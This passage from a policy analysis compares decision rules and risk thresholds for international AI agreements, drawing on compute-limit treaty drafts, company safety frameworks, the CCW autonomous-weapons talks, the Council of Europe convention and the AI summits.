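| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training | Above 10²² FLOP, up to the relevant ban | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Owning a group of connected AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Chips must be in a monitored facility |

The compute threshold for banning new training is lower than what some developers already used in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

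Under the draft, a government could not approve an individual training run above the limit on the grounds that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. But a technical body could exempt activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the limit. A reluctant state would probably focus on this list, since an exemption for "medical technology" could cover a very general model that a company marketed to hospitals. However, the United States and China could each veto an exemption.

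Both countries' inspectors would also have to approve every training run between the monitoring limit and the ban. One refusal would stop the run, just as one objection can stop a shipment under the West African convention.

The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could restore the old limits by withholding approval.

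Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Scholefield and colleagues think governments may act only after seeing concrete harm. Even so, both texts show where a future negotiator could loosen a threshold.

### "Severe risks" in the Seoul commitments

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, and 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats the statement and the commitments as the start of efforts to set thresholds for AI capabilities that could cause mass harm.

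This wording leaves a developer as much discretion as "overriding" leaves an arms exporter. It does not specify how severe a harm must be or what counts as adequate mitigation, and each company writes its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of 12 company policies that found capability thresholds in 9 and conditions for halting development in 8. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time only 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. One of those thresholds referred to a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons such as biological or nuclear ones.

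*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that, by 2026, the thresholds that followed from the Seoul summit were still mostly expressed in words or based on capabilities. The closest thing to a common numerical threshold in law is probably the performance score in the 2025 European chip controls, but it only triggers a licence application.

### Two objections

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" have filled a gap left by governments. They say these groups use fears of an arms race with China and of human extinction to justify adopting AI quickly and holding it to weaker thresholds than other dangerous technologies. They say the groups have also borrowed terms from safety engineering,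 such as "safety case", and changed their meaning, so a system can appear to meet a standard that nobody has applied to it.

Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks but let society decide what level is acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

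The argument fits the company commitments well, because the companies both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues, who view company frameworks more favourably, also warn that one developer's weak threshold puts pressure on the others. They report that Anthropic removed its undecided category for cyber risk from its policy in February 2026, though it continued to test for such risks. The argument is weaker against the treaty proposals. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, and their compute limit is the strictest of the four.

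James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) raises a different objection. He thinks people understand AI too poorly to write durable thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts missile exports, can use range and payload as thresholds because they directly measure what a missile can do. Lewis sees no equivalent measure for AI. He considers calls for a new agreement premature and would rather extend existing ones, such as the ban on biological weapons.

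The computation needed for a given capability has fallen rapidly, which supports his view. But a threshold that doesn't last can still be useful if governments can update it, as they did several times with limits on ozone-depleting gases. Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback, because in the meantime each state or company chooses its own threshold.

Lewis writes that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A country negotiating an AI agreement could do the same with any numerical threshold. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would have left out DeepSeek-V3 but would probably have covered the largest American models of the time.

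### A decision on an open-weight release

Suppose a company asks its government for permission to publish the weights of a new model. Evaluators put the chance of severe misuse between 2% and 10%, and such misuse would cause 1,000 units of harm. Publication would bring 60 units of benefit to researchers and businesses. One possible treaty requires refusal if the chance of severe misuse is above 1%. Another has a balancing clause that requires refusal only if the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

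| Estimated chance of severe misuse | Expected harm | Benefit | Fixed 1% limit | Balancing clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 60 | Refuse | Approve |
| 6% | 60 | 60 | Refuse | Approve |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the balancing clause, whether a government can approve the release depends on whose estimate it uses. A government that wants the release can rely on the most optimistic evaluators, or average the two ends of the range and approve at exactly 6%. It can also raise its estimate of the benefit. If it raised that to 110 units, it could approve the release even on the most pessimistic estimate.

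A fixed limit avoids this problem only when the evaluators' estimates all fall on the same side of it. Here they do, because 1% is below the whole range. If a reluctant state had negotiated a limit of 5%, the government could again approve the release by choosing the lower estimate.

The strict limit could also be a mistake. Refusing to publish the weights gives up 40 units of net benefit if the true chance is 2%, but avoids a net loss of 40 units if it is 10%. If both are equally likely, publishing has an expected value of zero.

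However, the government could wait. Suppose another year of testing would show which estimate is right, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 10 units. If the chance turned out to be 2%, the government could approve the release for a net gain of 30. If it were 10%, the government could refuse and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 15 units on average, compared with zero for approving the release immediately.

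Waiting matters less for arms exports than for the release of AI model weights, because a government can revoke an export licence before delivery but cannot recall published weights. An agreement that applied the same threshold to both decisions would in practice be more permissive for AI, because a mistaken approval of a release would be permanent.

The company could offer the model as an online service instead, which would let it block users or withdraw access later. If this cut the chance of severe misuse by 90%, the range would fall to between 0.2% and 1%. The fixed limit would then permit the service at every estimate, and so would the balancing clause if the benefit were 50. Anterola and colleagues argue that how a company releases a model should be part of the threshold, because users of open weights can remove safeguards and build the model into other tools.

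### Whether numbers are harder to weaken than words

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because such limits prevent disputes about what words mean. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. If the treaty had instead banned "substantial" explosions, each side could have defined that word for itself.

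Numerical thresholds also make concessions easier to see. Lawyers still disagree about how much replacing "substantial" with "overriding" weakened the Arms Trade Treaty. If a draft raised the threshold for a compute ban from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, anyone could see that it allowed training runs 100 times larger. A government that asked for the change would find it harder to claim it was only clarifying the text.

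A reluctant state would therefore have good reason to leave the number alone and bargain over exemptions and measurement, which attract less attention. The baseline for measuring risk may matter most. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI considers "marginal risk", which takes account of what other developers do. If a similar model is already public and creates nine tenths of the danger in the release example, a treaty that counts only the additional risk would lower the range from 2–10% to 0.2–1%, and the 1% limit would no longer require refusal. Each release would then make the next one easier to approve. The Dutch government's lawyers made a similar argument about F-35 parts.

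Drafters could protect a numerical threshold by specifying in the treaty how to measure it. For a risk limit, they could name the baseline and require governments to use the highest credible estimate when evaluators disagree. For a capability test, they could fix the number of attempts and the computing budget. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a similar protection for compute. Operations are counted both at a standard level of precision and as the developer performed them, and the higher total applies, so a developer can't reduce its total by changing the number format.

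Drafters could also make a compute limit fall automatically, for example by a factor of three each year, unless the parties agreed to stop the reductions. A state that opposed a lower limit would then need the others' consent to keep the limit where it was. But a limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week. Inspectors would have little chance of finding every group of chips that small.

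The more exactly a treaty defines its threshold, the more easily developers can design around it. A company might train a dangerous model with slightly less computation than the limit, much as a chip designer can spread the same performance over a larger chip. A general duty to stop any model that poses a "substantial risk" would cover this case, but states would again have to argue about what "substantial" means. The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues uses both methods, with a number to select models for testing and a verbal standard to decide whether development must stop. A reluctant state could accept a low compute threshold in that treaty while giving up little, if it kept control over the meaning of "unacceptable".

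## How consensus has worked in AI negotiations so far

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without a human doing so. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. These talks are probably the closest AI parallel to the Arms Trade Treaty, although they cover weapons the parties may want to use themselves, not only exports.

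Negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons moved slowly. The parties held three informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and set up a formal expert group in 2016. At their review conference in December 2021, dozens of countries wanted a ban, but the parties agreed only to let the group continue. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021) attributes this outcome to opposition from Russia, the United States and others. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would help clarify existing law. The Swiss delegation complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule, according to the German magazine Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

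In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Governments could therefore draft rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, considered this mandate far from a real negotiation. But it did lead to a draft, which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks.

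### Human control

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. Its preamble described the wording as provisionally agreed, with no part final until the whole text was.

Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "human judgment and control" at an online consultation in May 2025, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel was concerned that the phrase, read as a single idea, suggests that a person must supervise the weapon for as long as it operates. To address this concern, the July 2026 draft stated that the phrase did not necessarily mean constant direct control. In August the chair went further and suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgment".

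Delegates debated the change on 1 September. An automatic transcript of that afternoon, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records support from Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom. Canada and Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Norway was very sceptical and considered even the original wording a major concession. Pakistan objected that "control" without the word "human" could be read to mean that a machine might control itself. The British delegate thought the broader term was more accurate, because armed forces control weapons through their systems of governance as well as through the person using them.

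The chair's new text also let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's expected effects that it would comply with the law of armed conflict. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy radar vehicles in a valley over the next six hours. She checks that no civilians are there and reasonably concludes that the attack will be lawful. After two hours, refugees enter the valley. Norway and Pakistan worried that such a commander would already have met the chair's requirement, even if she had no way to recall the drones.

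Ireland proposed requiring people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment while a weapon operates. Norway suggested adding that this included cases where changing circumstances required a new assessment. Colombia, Pakistan and Panama supported the Irish approach, but Israel had serious concerns about it. Singapore pointed to air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Norway replied that a person would need this capacity only at the moments when the law required a judgment.

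Singapore's objection was about what is technically possible, and delegates could probably have met it with an exception for defence against incoming missiles. Israel's objection was broader, because Israel wanted to remove the human determination altogether and require only that the weapon's use comply with the law.

Delegates settled this part of the text in private, so the adopted wording may have been different again. But on the last day Türkiye still referred to "control and human judgment", which suggests that the reversed order remained. As with "overriding" in the Arms Trade Treaty, negotiators changed the meaning of a rule by moving a word they had already accepted.

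They also disagreed about a list of practical measures, such as limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate. Under the December draft, states "should ensure" human control through these measures. Bangladesh, Egypt and the ICRC did not want the measures to become optional, while Canada and Israel did not regard them as obligations. The chair found an opening sentence that, in Norway's view, made them neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan, which wanted them to be mandatory, was willing to accept this ambiguity.

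One of the December measures limited the number of attacks a weapon could carry out on its own. The chair's August text omitted it, and Ireland, Nigeria, Norway and Portugal asked for it to be restored. Without this limit, a drone restricted to two hours and ten square kilometres could still attack dozens of vehicles with no new decision by a person.

### Weapons with unpredictable effects

The closest thing to a risk threshold in the draft was a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. The draft did not specify how accurately those effects had to be anticipated. If a weapon hit the wrong object in 3 of 100 simulated attacks, one government could argue that it had anticipated a 3% error rate, and another could argue that nobody could anticipate which attacks would go wrong.

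The United States opposed this ban on 2 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript. It could work with anticipating and limiting effects, but it did not want a new prohibition on something existing rules already covered. The chair did not mention the ban when he listed his main changes the next morning, so it probably stayed in the draft.

A related requirement became stricter during the negotiations. According to Reaching Critical Will, participants at a consultation before the March 2026 session complained that earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. The July draft restored it and also required explainability. Pakistan argued that these four qualities served different purposes. People can judge an attack in advance only if the weapon is predictable and reliable, and investigators can find out what went wrong only if its decisions are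 traceable and explainable.

The chair then removed the word "adequately" from before "predictable and reliable". Türkiye wanted it back because no one can guarantee that a learning system will be completely predictable. The United Arab Emirates noted that the group had not agreed on definitions of several of these terms, and Russia would not accept the terms without definitions. The United States suggested a shorter passage about testing a weapon's reliability.

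Russia may have asked for definitions because researchers do not agree on what it means for a complex AI system to be explainable. It may also have wanted to delay the rule, and the transcripts don't show which motive mattered more. The chair kept all the concepts in his next draft and added an explanation of what they required. Although several sceptical governments had a veto, they had not got the provision removed by that stage.

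### The deleted rule on manufacture and transfer

The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures. This provision was the most similar to the Arms Trade Treaty because it would have restricted what states could sell.

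Türkiye asked on 2 September for the provision to be deleted. Its delegate argued that the law of armed conflict governs how states use weapons and bans their production only through specific treaties, such as the one on chemical weapons. In Türkiye's view, a non-binding text should not create a new duty that affects defence planning and industrial policy.

The chair removed the whole paragraph the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Armenia would also have liked the draft to address irresponsible transfers and diversion.

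The wishes of the leading AI powers don't fully explain this loss. Türkiye, which makes and exports military drones but is not one of the countries that dominate AI, argued most explicitly for deletion. Under a voting rule, the chair would have had less reason to satisfy Türkiye. The paragraph had been in the provisionally agreed text nine months earlier, but that gave it little protection.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Change by early September 2026 | Positions |
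|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Israel, Japan and the UK in favour; Norway and Pakistan sceptical |
| Number of attacks | Limited | Omitted in August | Ireland, Nigeria, Norway and Portugal wanted it back |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | Limit removed by July | The ICRC wanted a limit restored |
| Effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use banned | Ban probably kept | United States opposed |
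| Predictability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required, with an explanation | Pakistan in favour; Russia, the UAE and the US had doubts |
| Manufacture and transfer | Restricted | Deleted | Türkiye sought deletion; Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted it |

The limit on targets mattered most to the ICRC. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but it may be carrying only civilians by the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon could fail to detect the change. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not include. The ICRC still urged states to start negotiations on the basis of that draft.

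### Agreement in September, deadlock in November

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners criticised leading countries for stalling. But the agreement included Russia and the United States, and it was more than many people would have predicted in 2021.

Delegations found it easier to compromise because the text was not binding. France reminded the others that they had no mandate to write a treaty, and Portugal thought this gave them more room to be flexible. Several governments that wanted strict rules accepted the draft as a minimum to build on. Switzerland warned that weakening the text further could endanger the whole package, which shows that states wanting stricter rules could also threaten to withhold consensus.

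Türkiye joined only after putting its interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it understood that the text created no new legal obligations and set no new standard on human control. It also insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Türkiye used its statement to limit what it was accepting, whereas New Zealand and Switzerland had used declarations to give "overriding risk" a stricter meaning.

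Ten weeks later, the parties had to decide whether to turn the text into a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The review conference, which began on 16 November, ended in the early hours of 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

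The expert group will spend the next two years developing an instrument and can recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). This is a stronger mandate than the one agreed in 2021, which set no concrete goal. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty remained possible.

Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia obstructed the talks most openly, and its procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. The United States and Israel may have had less need to object while Russia was doing so.

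The two meetings involved almost the same states, the same subject and the same decision rule, and the technology can't have changed much in the ten weeks between them. The main difference was that the November decision could have led to legal obligations. A consensus rule therefore seems to cause the most trouble when an agreement would have real consequences for a state that is willing to block it.

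### What the General Assembly's votes add

Governments can also vote on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. Its first resolution on the subject passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it. Another passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against that one.

In November 2025, 156 states supported a third resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Five states voted against it, including Russia and now the United States. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution in the same committee, by the ICRC's count.

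The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, but it didn't adopt strict rules of its own on autonomous weapons. Its 2025 resolution asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), any of which can block an agreement, to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly probably returned the matter to the CCW because the main military powers take part in it. Diplomats had warned in 2021 that a ban would achieve little if it covered only countries that did not make these weapons.

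Voting for such a resolution also requires very little of a government. Only 42 states told the expert group in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

Those 66 parties would not have been enough under a two-thirds rule if all 128 had voted, because 86 votes would have been needed. The nearly 100 countries that wanted binding rules in November could have reached that number if at least 86 of them were parties and voted for a mandate. So the consensus rule probably prevented treaty negotiations from starting. It is much less certain that the rule prevented effective limits on the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, since Israel, Russia and the United States could have refused to join a treaty.

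### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI.

Early drafts covered both public bodies and private companies. The United States wanted to limit the obligations on companies and, according to press reports at the time, had support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The European Commission wanted companies covered. A December 2023 draft set out several options.

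The final Article 3 is a compromise. The convention's rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", but can choose between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice. Two parties could therefore treat the same chatbot company very differently and both comply.

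Negotiators also agreed to a broad exception under which a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these activities must still respect applicable international law. National defence is outside the treaty. The drafters set no common level of risk at which a party must stop an AI system. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, so each government sets its own threshold.

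Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI treaty tried to reach consensus, but the Council's Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. As observers, the United States, Canada and Japan had no vote. They could still influence the text because European governments wanted them to join and American companies make many of the most capable models. The treaty's flexible treatment of companies is therefore better evidence of the influence of leading AI states than of the effect of a veto.

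Uncertainty about the technology explains less in this case, because governments already knew how to regulate companies and the European Union was completing a detailed law that did so. Differences between legal systems and the United States' reluctance to accept new duties for its industry probably mattered more.

The concession brought in signatures. The European Union, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. But the convention can take effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and countries don't always ratify what they sign. The United States, for example, signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it.

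### Summit declarations

AI summits are a useful comparison because their declarations are voluntary, so a country that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it. The host still has a reason to satisfy the most important governments, since their absence from the list of endorsers would be embarrassing.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not define an unacceptable level of risk. The commitments companies made at Seoul the following year came closer to doing so, but left each company to set its own thresholds.

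The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from risk thresholds. About 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no threshold for dangerous models. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech, while the British government thought the statement did not adequately address national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. A stricter text might have satisfied some British concerns but would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

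At New Delhi in February 2026, China, the United Kingdom and the United States all endorsed the declaration. The United Kingdom and the United States had stayed out in Paris. The New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary cooperation, again set no common risk threshold, and was no stricter or more precise than the Paris text.

No state had a formal veto over these declarations, so the consensus rule can't be the main reason they lack thresholds. Technical uncertainty probably contributed at Bletchley, when governments had only begun to build institutes that could test advanced models. By 2026 they had better tests and could have used companies' thresholds as a starting point. The omission that year seems to have had more to do with political priorities, including many countries' wish to discuss access to AI and its economic benefits.

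### The UN dialogue and the US–China channel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. It is a forum for all UN members, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts. Governments excluded military uses of AI from both, and gave neither the power to set binding limits.

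The consensus behind the resolution did not last. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The Assembly decides by majority, so the American objection did not stop the panel. Overriding the objection also had few consequences for the other countries, since the experts can assess evidence but cannot require any state or company to act on it.

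The United States and China can negotiate without the rest of the UN, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They are two of the countries whose participation matters most to any limit on advanced models. But an agreement between two states requires unanimity, so either can block a strict duty to report or stop an activity.

The two governments may do better to leave "incident" undefined at first, because officials can exchange warnings without agreeing on how much harm justifies a call. If they later want the channel to trigger an obligation, such as suspending a model that has attacked the other country's computers, they will have to define the threshold and decide who judges whether an incident has crossed it.

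## Decision rules for an international AI agreement

The Arms Trade Treaty is an imperfect guide to an AI agreement. Advanced AI has fewer suppliers than the arms trade, and inspectors could check some of their work more easily, which should help governments agree. But AI also changes much faster, and one state outside an agreement can do more damage, so a veto does more harm.

### How AI differs from the arms trade

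Ten states account for about 88% of the world's major arms exports, and advanced AI seems to be more concentrated. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* cites a Stanford University count of notable models released in 2025, with 59 from American developers and one from British developers. China is the United States' closest rival. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

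An agreement on the most advanced models therefore needs support from only a few governments. But no other country can replace the United States or China, so either could ruin an agreement by staying out, whatever the voting rule. A formal veto adds little to their power and much more to that of a state such as Türkiye, which successfully argued that the autonomous weapons text should drop its rule on transfers.

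An arms treaty still stops some of its members' dangerous exports when other states stay out. With AI, a single release may cause most of the harm, because people everywhere can copy published weights. Suppose three states could each allow the release of a dangerous model, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so in a given year. Without an agreement, the chance of at least one release is 87.5%. A treaty that stops two of the states lowers that chance to 50%, which prevents about 43% of the expected harm if one release does as much damage as three. If harm rose in proportion to the number of releases, as it roughly does with shipments of rifles, the same treaty would prevent two thirds of the expected harm.

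Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A partial agreement could still prevent much of the damage from models that developers run as online services, because that damage depends on how many people use them.

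The Arms Trade Treaty has no inspectors, and outsiders rarely see the evidence behind an export licence. A limit on training compute would be easier to check because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares this task with nuclear inspections. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, although earlier, weaker ones missed secret facilities. Baker concludes that checking AI chips could become about as manageable if engineers first find affordable ways to verify how a chip has been used without exposing its owner's data. These checks would help only with limits on computation, and inspectors would still have no easy way to check a government's judgment that a risk of misuse was acceptable.

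An arms exporter seldom suffers from the weapons it sells, whereas a government that permits a dangerous model puts its own citizens at risk. This should make the main AI states more willing to accept a strict threshold than arms exporters were. So far it hasn't had that effect on the United States. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A government worried about its own citizens can also pass domestic rules, which it can change without other states' agreement.

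Technical progress makes a veto over updates especially damaging, because a compute threshold that nobody revises becomes more permissive as capabilities require less computation. The parties to the Arms Trade Treaty had to wait six years before they could propose an amendment. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 729 in six years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

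### Consensus and a fallback vote

If all 193 members of the United Nations negotiated an AI agreement by consensus, any of them could block it, including the many that develop no advanced models. If adopted, the text would bind only the states that ratified it. The main danger, apart from a permissive threshold, is that an unrelated dispute stops the talks. Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty partly because it wanted a ban on arming rebels, and a government could block an AI text over sanctions or access to chips.

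Consensus can also prevent members from removing a state that obstructs their work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI from security agreements, points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that some members would oppose removing Russia even if many others wanted to.

States could instead agree at the start to adopt the text by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus by a set date. In 2013, by contrast, the General Assembly voted on wording that delegates had negotiated while each state held a veto. With a fallback vote fixed in advance, a single objector could only delay the text, and blocking it would take more than a third of the states voting. The agreement would still bind only states that ratified it.

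Under a two-thirds rule, if every UN member voted, 129 states could adopt a text over the objections of both the United States and China. Most of those 129 would be voting to limit a kind of AI development they don't do themselves. The United States and China, the two main AI states, could refuse to ratify the result, as the nuclear powers did with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States might not attend the negotiations, since it made consensus a condition of joining the Arms Trade Treaty talks.

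A fallback may also go unused, as it has at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences. A fixed date for using the fallback would make this less likely because the chair wouldn't have to decide when efforts at consensus had failed.

### A small founding group

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would start with the United States and China. The two countries' Executive Council would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and adopt amendments, all by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement without joining the council, and they could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Scher and colleagues prefer this arrangement because an agreement can respond faster when fewer states have to approve a change.

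Countries might accept these terms to keep their access to AI chips, since only parties to the agreement could own large groups of them. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it makes most of the chips but most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

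In a council of two, both members must still agree, and a dispute about another subject can prevent them from making decisions. The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and left disputes to a commission in which both sides had to agree. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty has since expired. Wasil and colleagues conclude that agreements between two states can avoid gridlock but may break down when relations worsen.

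The United States and China are also far from a binding agreement on AI. In November 2026, their presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement after the meeting included this. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

A group of allies is easier to assemble. In the same month, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, although advanced chip production depends heavily on both. China's foreign ministry objected to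 closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

A group of states could probably agree on a strict threshold sooner without China. But China would have little reason to adopt a rule written by states that also want to restrict its access to technology. The members might then relax their own limits for fear of falling behind China.

### Majorities that include the main AI states

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a broad AI agreement could give leading AI states permanent seats or extra voting power. Some existing bodies do something similar. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board. The council that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention has 41 members, and some of each region's seats go to the countries with the most advanced chemical industries. The council decides most matters by a two-thirds majority, so those countries have guaranteed seats but no individual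 veto.

An AI agreement could require two majorities, as the Montreal Protocol does for developing and developed countries. Suppose it has 40 parties, including six main AI states, and all vote. A change would need the support of two thirds of the parties and a majority of the six. Any 14 parties could block it, and so could any three of the AI states, but no single state could. An adopted change would bind every party, including those that voted against it.

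The result depends on how negotiators count votes among the main AI states. If they weighted votes by computing power, a country with more than half of it would regain its veto. If each of the six states had one vote, four countries with small AI industries could outvote the United States and China. Either might then leave, and the agreement would lose much of its value. Governments would also argue about which countries the six should be, and a fixed list would become outdated as others built large data centres.

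### Updates that take effect unless states object

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the compute threshold to national AI Safety Institutes. They cite one proposal to revise such thresholds at least once a year and another to revise them as often as every couple of months. Diplomats rarely amend treaties that quickly. To solve this problem, negotiators could let a technical body's update take effect automatically unless enough states object within a fixed period. A state that opposed an update would then need allies to block it, and any update that wasn't blocked would bind every party.

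Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one member requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it within 12 hours. By contrast, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, emergency changes to compute limits lapse unless the treaty's Executive Council approves them.

An automatic update would fail if governments didn't trust the body that proposed it. Officials could tighten a limit by mistake, or relax one under pressure from companies. To reduce the second danger, negotiators could let only stricter limits take effect automatically and require a vote for looser ones.

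The technical body would also need money and skilled staff. According to Lee and Hedlin, the main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. An international body that relied on the American agency's tests might learn too late that a threshold needed to change.

### Halving a compute threshold under three rules

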